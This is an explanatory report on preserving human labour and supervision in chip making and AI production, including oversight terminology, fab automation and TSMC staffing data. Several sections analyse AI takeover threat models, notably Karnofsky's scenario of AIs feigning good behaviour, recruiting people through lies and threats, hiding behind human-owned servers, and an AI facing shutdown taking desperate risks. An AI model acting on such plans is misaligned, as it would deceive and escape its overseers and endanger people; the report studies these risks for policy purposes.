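# Keeping humans in the loop of AI and chip production: requirements, evidence and how long it can last

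## People as workers and as supervisors in AI production

Making and running artificial intelligence requires people as both workers and supervisors. They do jobs that mines, chip factories, data centres and research laboratories cannot operate without, and they have the authority to approve, correct or stop what machines do. "Keeping humans in the loop" of AI and chip production is the policy idea that governments and companies should preserve both roles for as long as they can.

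In a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, the same engineer can be both supervisor and worker. For example, software detects that one machine is depositing a film slightly too thin and proposes a longer deposition time. An engineer has to approve the change. She runs the new setting on a few experimental wafers, compares their electrical test results with the usual ones, and signs. The next night the same machine stops because the lift that raises the wafers is sticking. She opens the chamber, takes out the parts around the lift, replaces the one that jams, and enters the new part's serial number in the machine's log.

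This engineer is imaginary, but her two tasks are ordinary. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, a fab engineer's account of factory automation, describes the same steps for a process change: permission to run experimental wafers, a review of the electrical results, then permission to apply the change to every wafer. It also gives sample maintenance notes about sticking lifts and dead components that someone removed and replaced by hand. Its author says they do not work in a leading-edge fab. Software that proposes the change is newer. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a language-model agent that edits the recipes for optical proximity correction, which adjusts the pattern on a lithography mask so that the printed shape comes out right. With ten runs of a commercial correction tool per case, the agent reached a lower maximum placement error than seven competing methods on both chip layers tested. The test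 was a benchmark, not a production line, and a measured improvement was enough to update the recipe.

If the engineer vanished, she could no longer repair the jammed lift or approve the new deposition time, but the fab depends on her differently for each task. The repair is a case of labour dependence, in which production fails or shrinks sharply if people stop working in it. The approval is a supervisory role, which combines recognised authority with the practical ability to approve, correct or stop a system. The new deposition time waits for her only because somebody configured the fab's software to require a signature. A manager could delete that step in an afternoon and the change would take effect without her, but the lift would still be jammed. The fab may therefore require her approval without needing it for production.

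A process can have a human supervisor even if nobody needs that person's work. Much of a modern fab already runs without human sign-off. *Semiconductor Fabs III* describes software that checks before each job that the machine is free, qualified and correctly set, then selects the recipe. At some steps, the software also uses measurements from the previous step to adjust time, power or pressure. A company could add a supervisor by requiring an engineer to approve each adjustment, but it would probably lose output. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an extreme example in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A person who teams up with a chess program can still draw against another program, provided the person defers to the machine on every move. She calls the human in that team "pure deadweight". A tournament rule could still require a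 human player indefinitely.

AI can also direct human workers, at least in the laboratory. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) presents APEX, a system that guides a person through chip-making steps using a mixed-reality headset. With most of the know-how coming from the system, a first-time user carried out a complete reactive-ion etch, in which a plasma eats away chosen material, with a procedural accuracy that the paper calls comparable to experts'. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, describes a more extreme case, in which unskilled labourers sustain an AI population while wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them. These workers would be indispensable but would have no say. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, accepted that this was theoretically possible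 but doubted that people would put up with it.

Real jobs often mix labour and supervision so thoroughly that the people doing them don't notice the difference. In *Available Is Not In Control*, Shteinberg (2026) draws on more than a decade in high-volume fabs to describe a deposition chamber that fails at 2 a.m. and comes back forty minutes later. The operator wants to send it wafers at once because a later step is running out of work, but the shift's group leader wants to run test wafers first. Somebody must choose within minutes, on partial data. Shteinberg argues that people will keep making this decision, for two reasons. The first is that experienced staff recognise a particular chamber's warning signs from memory and feel, a claim about labour that better software could overturn. The second is that software can recommend but "cannot own the consequence", which is about responsibility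 and would still apply if the software became the better judge. The essay is a practitioner's opinion and offers no measurements for either claim.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual term, "human in the loop", blurs this difference. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*, a speaker dismisses the "lights-out" factory because "you're always going to need some humans in the loop", meaning workers who build and program robots. In the title of a SEMICON Korea talk, *Proactive Yield Maximization in Photolithography via Human-in-the-Loop AI*, the same phrase describes a type of software.

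In a stricter usage, a person is in the loop when a machine's action cannot take effect until that person acts or approves. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. People are out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can approve the action or intervene in time.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define these terms causally. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. This role is constitutive because the person's act is part of how the decision comes about. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, whenever nobody outside it steps in, but the person could prevent, change or override one. This role is corrective. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a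 switch.

Older scales of automation treat the line between worker and supervisor as one more small step towards autonomy. On the scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. An engineer in a fab who is reviewing a new deposition time might see the same screen and press the same button in both cases. The difference matters if she falls asleep before responding. Under an approval rule the old deposition time stays in force, but under a ten-minute veto window the new one takes effect and the next wafers run with it.

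By the same test, a mandatory sign-off is always a gate, even when it has become routine. A watcher who sees nothing wrong and leaves the process alone has no causal effect on that output, but Baum and Laux do not consider the watching idle, because the watcher would have intervened if the output had been faulty.

Corrective control also varies with its timing:

- Synchronous control lets a person stop or change a decision before it takes effect, as when an operator watches a live dashboard.
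- Asynchronous control comes afterwards. Someone reads the logs each day or each week and adjusts how the system will behave from then on.
- Anticipatory control sets limits in advance on what the system may do, and someone revises those limits as experience comes in.

Baum and Laux illustrate the mixture with a self-driving car. The car may wait for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, choose its route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency faster than any driver could respond. People control the emergency braking only through its settings, such as the distance that triggers it. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore depends on the decision, in a car and even more so in a fab.

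*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes such a division in an experiment with a real deposition machine. The instructions to a language-model agent fixed the target, the working pressure, the gas flows and the calibration constants before the agent started, and its access credential allowed device commands only within a recipe. Within those limits, the agent worked out the layer times, chose the layer order and the valve settings, and decided at each fault pause whether to abort or retry. A human operator switched the control software into remote mode and answered the agent's questions. Most of the human influence over any single layer therefore came in advance. On Baum and Laux's account, that influence counts as anticipatory control if someone could revisit the limits in light of how the agent behaved, and as just design otherwise.

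In this scheme, an engineer can be "constitutive" because company policy demands their signature or because no available software could supply their judgement. Baum and Laux classify how a decision comes about but not why the process works that way, so their gate covers both people whom production needs and people whom only a rule requires. Anyone who wants to know how long a human role will last also has to ask which of the two applies.

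Neither position, in the loop or on it, guarantees effective supervision. Baum and Laux use "human overseer" only for someone who has been systematically prepared and can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A person who clicks "approve" on every item without judging any of them is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. This is nominal oversight, in which someone is formally in charge but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect others better than a perfunctory one in it, contrary to the common assumption that "in" is the stronger safeguard.

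They also see a problem when one person holds both positions, as the engineer does if she runs the process and is supposed to check it. Running the process makes her more familiar with it but less detached. If she knows the chamber only through the software's charts, her judgement may no longer be independent of what she is judging. They propose a second reviewer elsewhere in the organisation who looks at overall patterns, and displays that show the engineer where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

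### From minerals to a running model

The AI production chain is everything that makes and runs AI, and the fab is one link in it. Miners extract high-purity quartz and other minerals, and manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon wafers. Designers lay out a chip's circuits, and equipment makers build the machines that print, deposit and etch them. A fab houses hundreds or thousands of these machines in air that may contain no more than 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger per cubic foot. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that a leading-edge fab costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Building a fab takes about 6,000 construction workers and 9 million metres of cable, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. The finished chips go into servers in data centres, and power plants and grids supply the electricity.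 Researchers and engineers use the servers to train a model, which then runs for as long as someone keeps the power on and replaces what breaks.

People work at every one of these links, including some that are otherwise highly automated. Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, written for the chip industry's trade association, reports that preventive maintenance still relies heavily on manual work to inspect, replace and calibrate parts, despite rapid progress in AI that tunes the processes themselves.

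### Self-sufficient AI

Two writers have tried to define the point at which AI would stop depending on human labour. In a post reproduced by Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly disappeared and it had been loaded into robot bodies. He conceded that this is very hard to measure. He defined superintelligence separately, as the point at which people in the loop no longer add to productivity, and, like Cotra, used board games as his example.

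In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone that she called a self-sufficient AI population, and credited Buterin with a similar idea. Such a population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them. If every human suddenly died, the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. To do this, the machines must maintain what exists by repairing the grid and the buildings and eventually replacing the chips. They must also expand, which at some point means mining more quartz, making more wafers and building more facilities to house the chips.

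Buterin asks what an AI could do if it had physical bodies, whereas Cotra asks what AI systems and machines could do with what is actually in place. She imagines an AI clever enough to run every stage of production in a world where people still build and maintain the power plants. If those people died, the AI might struggle to build the robots it needed before the grid failed, though she allows that it might find a way around the problem. The difference matters for policy because, on Cotra's definition, a decision not to install machines can postpone self-sufficiency even after AI has the necessary skill. She doubts that the delay would last more than a couple of years.

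AI systems can depend on people to varying degrees before they become fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to track how that number falls and how much expertise those people must have. She also expects a period in which humans do scattered tasks and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. She thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty.

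Whether AI systems need human workers is a separate question from whether humans control them. A self-sufficient AI population could still have human supervisors who are able to stop it. Cotra notes that AI systems could also take effective control of the world while still depending on people for physical tasks.

That is why the proposal would both keep AI production dependent on human work and keep people in positions where they can approve, correct or stop what the machines do. A law or contract can create a supervisory role directly, but workers remain necessary only if machines that could do their jobs are not built or not used.

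It is unclear whether the proposal would help, because it assumes that an AI system that needs people has reason to keep them alive, and that people with authority over production would use that authority well. It is also unclear whether the proposal could last. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith expects "brute economic forces" to push people out of the loop wherever machines can replace them. The supervisory part depends on whether people whose job is to watch a machine notice when it goes wrong, which researchers can test.

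## Why AI's need for human workers could protect people

An AI system that killed the people who run its power stations would soon have no electricity. Several writers have argued from facts like this that human work protects human lives, at least for a while. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems need chips, electricity and repairs to keep running.
2. People supply all of these, and machines cannot yet replace them across the whole production chain.
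3. An AI system that killed everyone would therefore bring about its own end.
4. An AI system with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so it has a reason not to kill everyone.
5. That reason holds for as long as production needs people, who can use the time to make AI systems safer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could cause human extinction, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, replied that the AI could lose such a conflict too, because nobody would be left to run the power plants or make spare parts for the grid. The graphics processors that run AI models last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only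 a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

In February 2026 Noah Smith listed in Noahpinion what a self-sufficient AI would have to control: mining and processing minerals, making chips, building data centres and manufacturing robots. An AI that ran all of this could get rid of humanity without endangering its own future. Smith thinks this is some way off. Robots are still rudimentary, so AI will need people to act for it in the physical world "for years to come", and it also lacks capabilities such as long memory. His list leaves out electricity, which AI Impacts puts first.

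The second premise depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers use but nobody has written down. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee says he thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. He and Cotra discuss how an AI that had read everything about chipmaking but never run a fab would lack the same know-how. Cotra expects AI to gain it in one of two ways. Companies may train AI systems on it because automating those jobs is profitable, or the systems may become good enough at learning to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

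### How far the deterrent reaches

An AI system that would stop running without human workers can be deterred from killing them only if it cares about its future and judges its own abilities correctly. AI Impacts accepts that the argument fails for a system without long-term goals, but adds that such a system would also have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. It also concedes that an AI could commit murder-suicide, as some people do.

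A bigger gap is that an AI might misjudge its own abilities. AI Impacts says that an AI which had never made a chip would be risking its future on untested skills, and treats this as a reason for it to hold back. But an AI that overrated its skills would not recognise the risk. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down next month might recognise the risk and still take it, because a poor chance would be better than none.

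The argument also doesn't apply to people who use AI to kill. Smith worries most about a terrorist who gets an AI to design a hundred highly contagious, lethal viruses and to hack into automated laboratories that could make them. The AI's need for people to replace its graphics processors wouldn't deter such a terrorist, who doesn't care whether anyone will be left to do it.

Even for an AI that wants to survive, the deterrent may be weaker than it looks. A reader who commented on the AI Impacts essay agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but thought the interesting question was how many more. The reader complained that the essay leaves out the AI's perspective and so misses obvious ways to reduce the problem. Cotra mentions one in Planned Obsolescence: AI systems could first make their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the chips they already have.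 If an AI could keep the power on at a few data centres, it would have until its processors wore out, up to five to seven years, to learn to make chips, and perhaps longer if it kept some processors in reserve. The grid would fail long before the chips wore out, so keeping AI dependent on people might depend more on who repairs power lines than on who repairs lithography machines.

This protection also depends on which people the AI needs. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, out of a world population of about eight billion. If that is right, an AI that cared only about its supply chain would have a reason to spare perhaps one person in a hundred, along with whoever feeds and houses them. Lee thinks the number could be in the hundreds of millions, because a modern economy makes so many different things from so many different inputs. Even then, most people's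 work would not directly protect them.

An AI might quietly learn the missing skills first, but AI Impacts argues that to be confident in them it would have to practise making chips and running a grid, which people would notice much more easily than deception about its goals. This is a good reply if the AI has to practise in secret, but not if companies set up the practice themselves. A chipmaker that trains an AI to run its fab, because the fab then produces more, gives the AI the same practice that AI Impacts expects to raise the alarm, and nobody involved has reason to be alarmed.

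### Workers who can refuse

People who do necessary work can bargain by refusing to do it. A fab engineer who won't open a jammed chamber keeps that machine idle, and if enough of her colleagues join her, the company has to negotiate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. This argument applies even if AI has no goals of its own, because the other side may be an employer or a government.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. First, people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, economies and states need human labour and thought to function, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative even when nobody is voting on it. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit alignment. They consider it more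 important than deliberate steering and easier to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. When workers spend what they earn, they direct production towards things people want. States also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues partly attribute the spread of public schooling and political rights to this dependence, because governments needed skilled workers and motivated armies. They contrast this with rentier states, which live largely on oil or similar revenue. These states need their taxpayers less, can buy the loyalty of their elites and armies, and tend to be less accountable to everyone else.

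They argue that people can lose this influence even if no AI seeks power. Firms that can buy AI labour have less to fear from a strike. As wages shrink, households have less money to spend and so less influence over what is produced. Companies and workers may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes it more likely that AI will replace workers before the technology is ready. A government that taxes AI profits depends less on productive citizens, and one with automated police and armies has fewer officers and soldiers who might refuse an order.

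The obvious remedies can make matters worse. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and shares out the proceeds, people get an income, but they depend on the state for it, and the state depends less on them. Companies that gain from automation can also spend some of the gains on lobbying for more automation.

This argument rests on economics and history rather than on any measured loss of people's influence. The closest real-world case is the rentier state, but the comparison is imperfect because even an oil state still has human soldiers and officials. The general direction seems plausible to me only in the sense that any group loses bargaining power when others can replace its work. How quickly people would then lose political rights is much less certain.

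Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could slow the process by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own or do on their own, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors. They expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value companies give up by following a rule, the more reason they have to get around it.

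In *AI & Jobs*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes three answers to whether people could do without this leverage. One is the "thin veneer" view that welfare and democratic rights exist because people could otherwise stop working or revolt, so they won't outlast the need for workers. Spending power is no substitute, since a government that hands out money can also withhold it. Another is the "deep utopia" view that people share when they have enough. Leicht attributes this view to Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI. Mechanize argues for automating all jobs and cites centuries of growing welfare and charity.

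In Leicht's own "thick veneer" view, institutions would continue for some time out of habit. Welfare survives partly because most people work, face similar risks and can imagine themselves in a claimant's place. He expects that this sympathy would fade and welfare cuts would begin if only a small group of owners still mattered to the economy. By then, everyone else would have no leverage to reverse the cuts. He cites the recent American cuts to foreign aid as evidence that a rich country will drop even cheap programmes with large reported benefits when the recipients cannot push back. One case cannot establish the general claim, but it is evidence against the idea that low cost alone would protect welfare.

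His argument implies that human-in-the-loop rules give workers little leverage if they only preserve jobs as disguised welfare payments, because nobody loses much if those workers walk out. An engineer whose signature the law requires has slightly more leverage, because she can halt production by refusing to sign, but only while the state enforces the law. If she were the only one who could fix the machine, her leverage wouldn't depend on enforcement.

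Kulveit et al. and Leicht are concerned with work across the whole economy, but a policy that preserved jobs only in AI and chip production would give bargaining power to a small part of the population, which might use it to ask for better pay.

People also depend on AI. Smith notes that nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of it fairly soon. If that software stopped working and too few people could still program, people would begin to starve within weeks. This isn't one of his main worries, because several companies compete in AI and people could probably use another AI system to fix the problem. But an AI that could credibly threaten to stop the software would have the same kind of leverage over people that workers have when they threaten to strike.

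### Taking control while people are still needed

An AI that still needs human workers may be able to rule people even if it can't do without them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that AI systems with roughly human abilities want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it, and leaves their reasons for other essays. Using an earlier estimate by Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

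For most of Karnofsky's story, the AIs behave well and wait. They then recruit people with money, lies, threats or promises of better treatment after the takeover. The recruits rent servers and buy property, so the AIs' base officially belongs to people and the authorities struggle to recognise the danger. Because the plan depends on human labour, the AIs have a reason to keep their helpers alive, but no reason to leave them in charge.

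Working under an AI's direction need not look sinister. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, includes giving directions to humans and ordering materials in his definition of powerful AI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, imagines superintelligent systems coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones until robots can take over. Lee thinks a society in which people follow an AI's instructions through earpieces could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. In that period, AI would need people's physical labor but hardly any of their expertise. Workers could still refuse, but each would be easy to replace because anyone willing to follow the instructions could do the job.

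Workers would also have to know what they were helping to do before they could refuse. In the comments on an essay in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that an AI trying to build an army of killer robots would be found out, because a large factory needs a permit, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and skilled workers would realise what they were making. Another commenter described a warehouse where staff pick and pack items as software directs, and would never know if a rogue AI had chosen the destinations. Lee's argument is persuasive for weapons but much less so for chips, because an AI trying to increase chip production would share that goal with the workers' employer, and the workers would have nothing to report.

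The kind of danger therefore depends on how many workers AI needs. Cotra says "it really matters" for understanding the threat whether that number is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to sustain an AI takeover.

The more human workers an AI needs, the harder they are to recruit. Paying a million workers a million dollars each would take a trillion dollars, while paying a thousand workers the same amount would take a billion. If the work takes no special skill, finding a million volunteers means persuading roughly one person in 8,000 worldwide, while finding a thousand means persuading one in eight million. Guarding against a conspiracy of a million people mostly requires noticing it, but guarding against one of a thousand would require something closer to the vetting and protection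 that governments give to people who handle nuclear weapons.

AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or persuade the workers it needs. It argues that the AI would have to win over all the relevant people, who are scattered around the world, and that this is much harder than winning over a chosen few. This argument weakens as machines take over more jobs, because the AI then has fewer people to win over.

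Lee doubts that the workforce could shrink to thousands while people were still necessary. Even if robots did 99% of a job, someone would have to be on hand for the remaining 1%, and for a mine in Chile that person would have to be in Chile. Cotra pictures millions of robots with a few thousand people filling the gaps, but Lee thinks the gaps are too many and too far apart. He adds that if an AI civilisation needed only a thousand human bodies, it could use bad robots instead and keep repairing them. If Lee is right, AI would need many workers until general-purpose robots replaced them, and the stage at which a few captives could keep it running would be short or would never come.

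Cotra also warns against assuming that AI must take over the existing supply chain. She can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny self-replicating machines. An AI that succeeded would no longer need fabs, so preserving fab jobs would not protect people. Lee finds it plausible that such a technology would take decades to develop.

### Whether a very capable AI would want to live with people

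Smith accepts that a clever enough AI would get around any physical safeguard. He is still hopeful because he thinks an AI able to control the physical world would already have understood that peaceful coexistence is a better long-term bet than genocide. His evidence is that smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he "sort of" expects the same of smarter AI.

The comparison is weak on the most important point. Peace benefits rich societies because they trade with one another and can hurt one another, but an AI that no longer needed people and had nothing to fear from them would have neither reason to keep the peace. Smith's own essay compares an AI takeover with what European settlers did to Native American civilisation, a case in which the stronger party did not choose coexistence. *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025) also compares people asking what a superintelligence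 would do with ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would one day do to their anthills. Karnofsky expects that AI systems that defeated humanity would by default run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have, which might have nothing to do with human values.

Coexistence does not guarantee a good life either. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, even though nobody has decided to exterminate anyone.

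If Smith is right, human labour can still protect people before AI reaches that level of understanding. A system might become able to do great harm well before it is wise enough to see why it shouldn't, and until then its need for human workers to supply power and make repairs could restrain it.

### Who has proposed preserving the dependence

None of these writers makes the full proposal that governments preserve human work in AI and chip production as a safeguard against AI. AI Impacts makes the deterrence argument but recommends no employment policy. Cotra wants someone to measure how many people AI production needs, but does not propose keeping the number up. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence and suggest mandatory oversight and subsidised participation, though not specifically for the chip industry.

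Leicht would create incentives for human roles to "remain vital" in areas where AI advances more slowly, support workers who use AI so that full automation does not outcompete them, and require humans in the loop only where they contribute something. He wants to keep automation from advancing faster than institutions can cope with, and he would rather improve those institutions than slow AI down.

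The most explicit statement of this idea comes from a reader commenting on Lee's essay in Understanding AI. Lee had written that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. The reader suggested banning robots with that kind of dexterity: "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them." The proposal covers infrastructure maintenance and doesn't mention fabs, and the reader also defended it as a way to protect jobs. In the discussion, Lee recommended keeping AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, which would preserve human authority but not necessarily the need for human labour.

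A second reader thought a ban unnecessary. Repair robots could be legal as long as an on-site operator controlled them and nobody could control them over the internet. One operator might handle up to ten robots. This would keep a person in the loop at much lower cost, but nine out of ten repair workers would become unnecessary, and the tenth might be there only because of the rule. The first reader objected that inspectors cannot easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, but can see whether its hands are as capable as a person's. Since anyone who broke the rule would gain an economic advantage, the first reader wanted a rule that most of the world could enforce against the rest, and accepted that the cost would be huge.

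## What people still do in chip making, data centres and power supply

A ban on dexterous repair robots would protect jobs only where people still do the repairs. People still do them in chip factories, data centres and power grids, though the published evidence is far better for chip factories than for the other two. In a modern chip factory, machines carry the wafers, set the order in which they are processed and measure the results, while people keep the machines working and find out why a batch of chips has failed.

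The stages differ in how quickly production would suffer without people. A grid without repair crews would start losing lines with the next storm, while a fab could keep making chips from old designs for years without chip designers.

### Materials

The miners at the start of AI production may have the least say over it. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on tantalum, tin and tungsten, three metals that chip makers need. It links mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo and neighbouring countries to forced and child labour, and describes low wages, poor ventilation and long exposure to hazardous substances. Chip production depends on these miners' labour, but children and coerced adults can hardly use that to bargain, so they lack the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues attribute to workers in general.

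Between the mine and the fab, other companies refine the minerals into wafers, gases and chemicals. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, lists five major suppliers for each of five groups of materials in its annual report for 2025. That year it sent experts to suppliers' plants to train managers and front-line workers in statistical process control, which means plotting measurements over time to tell real drift from ordinary variation. The experts also helped set up real-time monitoring and advised on automating production lines, so at least some suppliers were still adding automation of a kind that TSMC already uses.

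If the suppliers' staff left, a fab could run on stored materials for a while. Replacing the suppliers' products would be slow, partly because suppliers keep some of their recipes secret. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of semiconductor workplaces in which 33% of chemical products contained at least one trade-secret ingredient. Qualifying a new chemical supplier takes two to three years, according to *The Silicon Leash*, a personal essay by the blogger dnhkng on why a superintelligent AI would need human chip makers.

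### Chip design

A chip can contain billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. Engineers describe what a circuit should do in a specialised programming language, and software turns the description into logic gates, positions them and routes the wires between them. The engineers choose the overall architecture, check that the result does what they meant, and decide when to release the final layout for mask making, a step called tape-out.

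Software also prepares the mask. Light bends as it passes through the mask's fine pattern, which blurs the printed shape. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, sells programs that simulate this blurring and calculate a corrected pattern. It increasingly uses machine learning to make the simulations more accurate and run them with less computing power. The language-model agent in *VPEvolve* worked on the same correction problem.

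TSMC reports that it is working with design-software companies on AI applications that improve designers' productivity, and on automating the transfer of analogue circuits from one manufacturing process to the next. Its descriptions include no measurements of how much engineering time the projects save, and do not show that a chip can now go from idea to tape-out without engineers.

Fabs could keep making existing chips without chip designers. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, and the masks for those products would still exist if every designer left tomorrow. AI systems would miss out on better chips, but they could still get more of the current ones. The deterrence argument concerns whether AI could survive without people, so technicians who repair etching machines matter more to it than processor designers do.

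### Wafer processing

A fab builds a chip in layers. For each layer, according to ASML, machines deposit a material, coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern onto it, bake and develop the film, etch away the exposed material, sometimes fire ions into the silicon, and strip off the remaining film. The whole process involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months.

**Transport.** People once moved wafers between these steps on trolleys. In a large modern fab, vehicles on overhead rails carry them in closed boxes that keep out dust. TSMC has extended this network to link separate fab areas, and its *Intelligent operations* describes mobile robots working alongside it. A system to restart the transport after an earthquake is still in development.

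**Scheduling.** Because the cycle repeats for every layer, a wafer returns to the same type of machine many times, where it competes with wafers at other stages of completion. Scheduling software has to account for delivery dates, machine availability and limits on how long a wafer may safely wait. TSMC has built AI into its dispatching system and reports that the system calculates faster and covers a wider range of decisions. TSMC doesn't say how many more wafers its fabs finish as a result.

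**Fault detection.** Sensors inside each machine record quantities such as temperature, pressure and gas flow. Software compares the readings with those from normal runs and can stop the machine if they diverge. In virtual metrology, a model uses the same readings to predict the thickness or width of a feature, so the fab doesn't have to measure every wafer. TSMC uses machine learning for fault detection, virtual metrology and spotting defects in images of wafers.

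**Process control.** When a measurement is off target, software can adjust the next run. Suppose a film grows at 2 nanometres per second and the target is 100 nanometres, so the machine runs for 50 seconds. The film comes out at 98. One reading cannot separate real drift from measurement noise, so a common type of controller corrects for only part of the gap. It keeps a running estimate of the offset:

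new offset = w × latest error + (1 − w) × old offset

The latest error is the measured thickness minus the thickness predicted from the growth rate, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. If w is one half and the previous offset estimate was zero, the new estimate is −1 nanometre. The controller then sets the next run to 50.5 seconds, which would give 101 nanometres at the nominal rate. If the shortfall persists, the run time settles near 51 seconds after several wafers and the films reach 100 nanometres.

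Lithography allows even finer adjustment, because it is the only step that treats each chip on the wafer separately. ASML sells instruments that measure how well one layer lines up with the layer below, and software that calculates corrections for each exposure. ASML's newest widely used machine prints up to 220 wafers an hour, which is too fast for an engineer to approve each correction.

The controller in the example cannot identify why the film was thin. The chamber might have aged normally, or a gas line might be clogging. If a line were clogging, longer runs would keep the films on target and hide the problem as it got worse. Fault detection might pick up the falling gas flow, but a person would still have to open the machine and clear the line.

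### The work left in the fab

TSMC's staff figures give some idea of how much human work remains after all this automation.

| Staff at TSMC | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 8,737 | 9,582 | +10% |
| Professionals | 40,477 | 44,690 | +10% |
| Assistant engineers and clerical staff | 10,207 | 11,368 | +11% |
| Technicians | 24,404 | 24,917 | +2% |
| Total | 83,825 | 90,557 | +8% |

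TSMC, one of the world's most automated manufacturers, added nearly 7,000 people in a year. Its revenue grew by 32% that year, about four times as fast as its workforce, and the number of technicians hardly rose. This is consistent with machines taking over routine handling while demand for engineers keeps growing. But revenue also depends on prices and on which chips customers buy, and new fabs may hire engineers long before they produce anything. The table also leaves out the equipment makers' employees who work in TSMC's buildings. A better measure would be how often a person has to step in per thousand wafers.

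The company doesn't seem to have people to spare. Taiwanese authorities fined it repeatedly in 2025 for exceeding the legal limit on working hours.

Maintenance accounts for much of the physical work. Parts inside a deposition or etching chamber wear out or collect residue, so technicians shut the machine down, open it, clean or replace the parts, pump the air out again and run test wafers before production restarts. The SEMI white paper on preventive maintenance found that this work remains largely manual even where AI tunes the process. Lee guesses that fabs have already automated most of their routine tasks and need people mainly because machines sometimes break. He says someone with very specific knowledge then has to be there on the night shift, but that he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

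Diagnosing a drop in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, takes more thought and less physical work. Engineers look at where the failed chips are on the wafer, trace which machines the affected wafers passed through, and compare them with wafers that came out well. They may also cut a chip open to find the fault under a microscope. A mistake at an early step may not show up until the final electrical test, after the fab has processed many more wafers in the same way.

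Better inspection tools and software help engineers find the cause of a defect faster by narrowing down the possibilities. ASML's eScan 1100 scans wafers with 25 electron beams at once, and the company says this can reveal problems up to a month and a half earlier than the final electrical tests. TSMC already uses software to detect and classify defects, and is introducing generative AI to speed up engineers' analysis. An engineer still has to propose a cause, test it and persuade colleagues to change the process. But this is office work of a kind that language models have quickly become better at, so people may not be needed for it for as long as they are for repairs.

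Recipe changes combine the two roles in this report's opening example, because the engineer who approves a change often also worked it out. The largest changes come with each new generation of chips. TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre process in 2025 while it developed two successors, and spent 6.5% of its revenue on research and development. If its process engineers left, a fab could keep using its existing recipes for as long as its machines and materials behaved as before, but it could not easily introduce the next generation.

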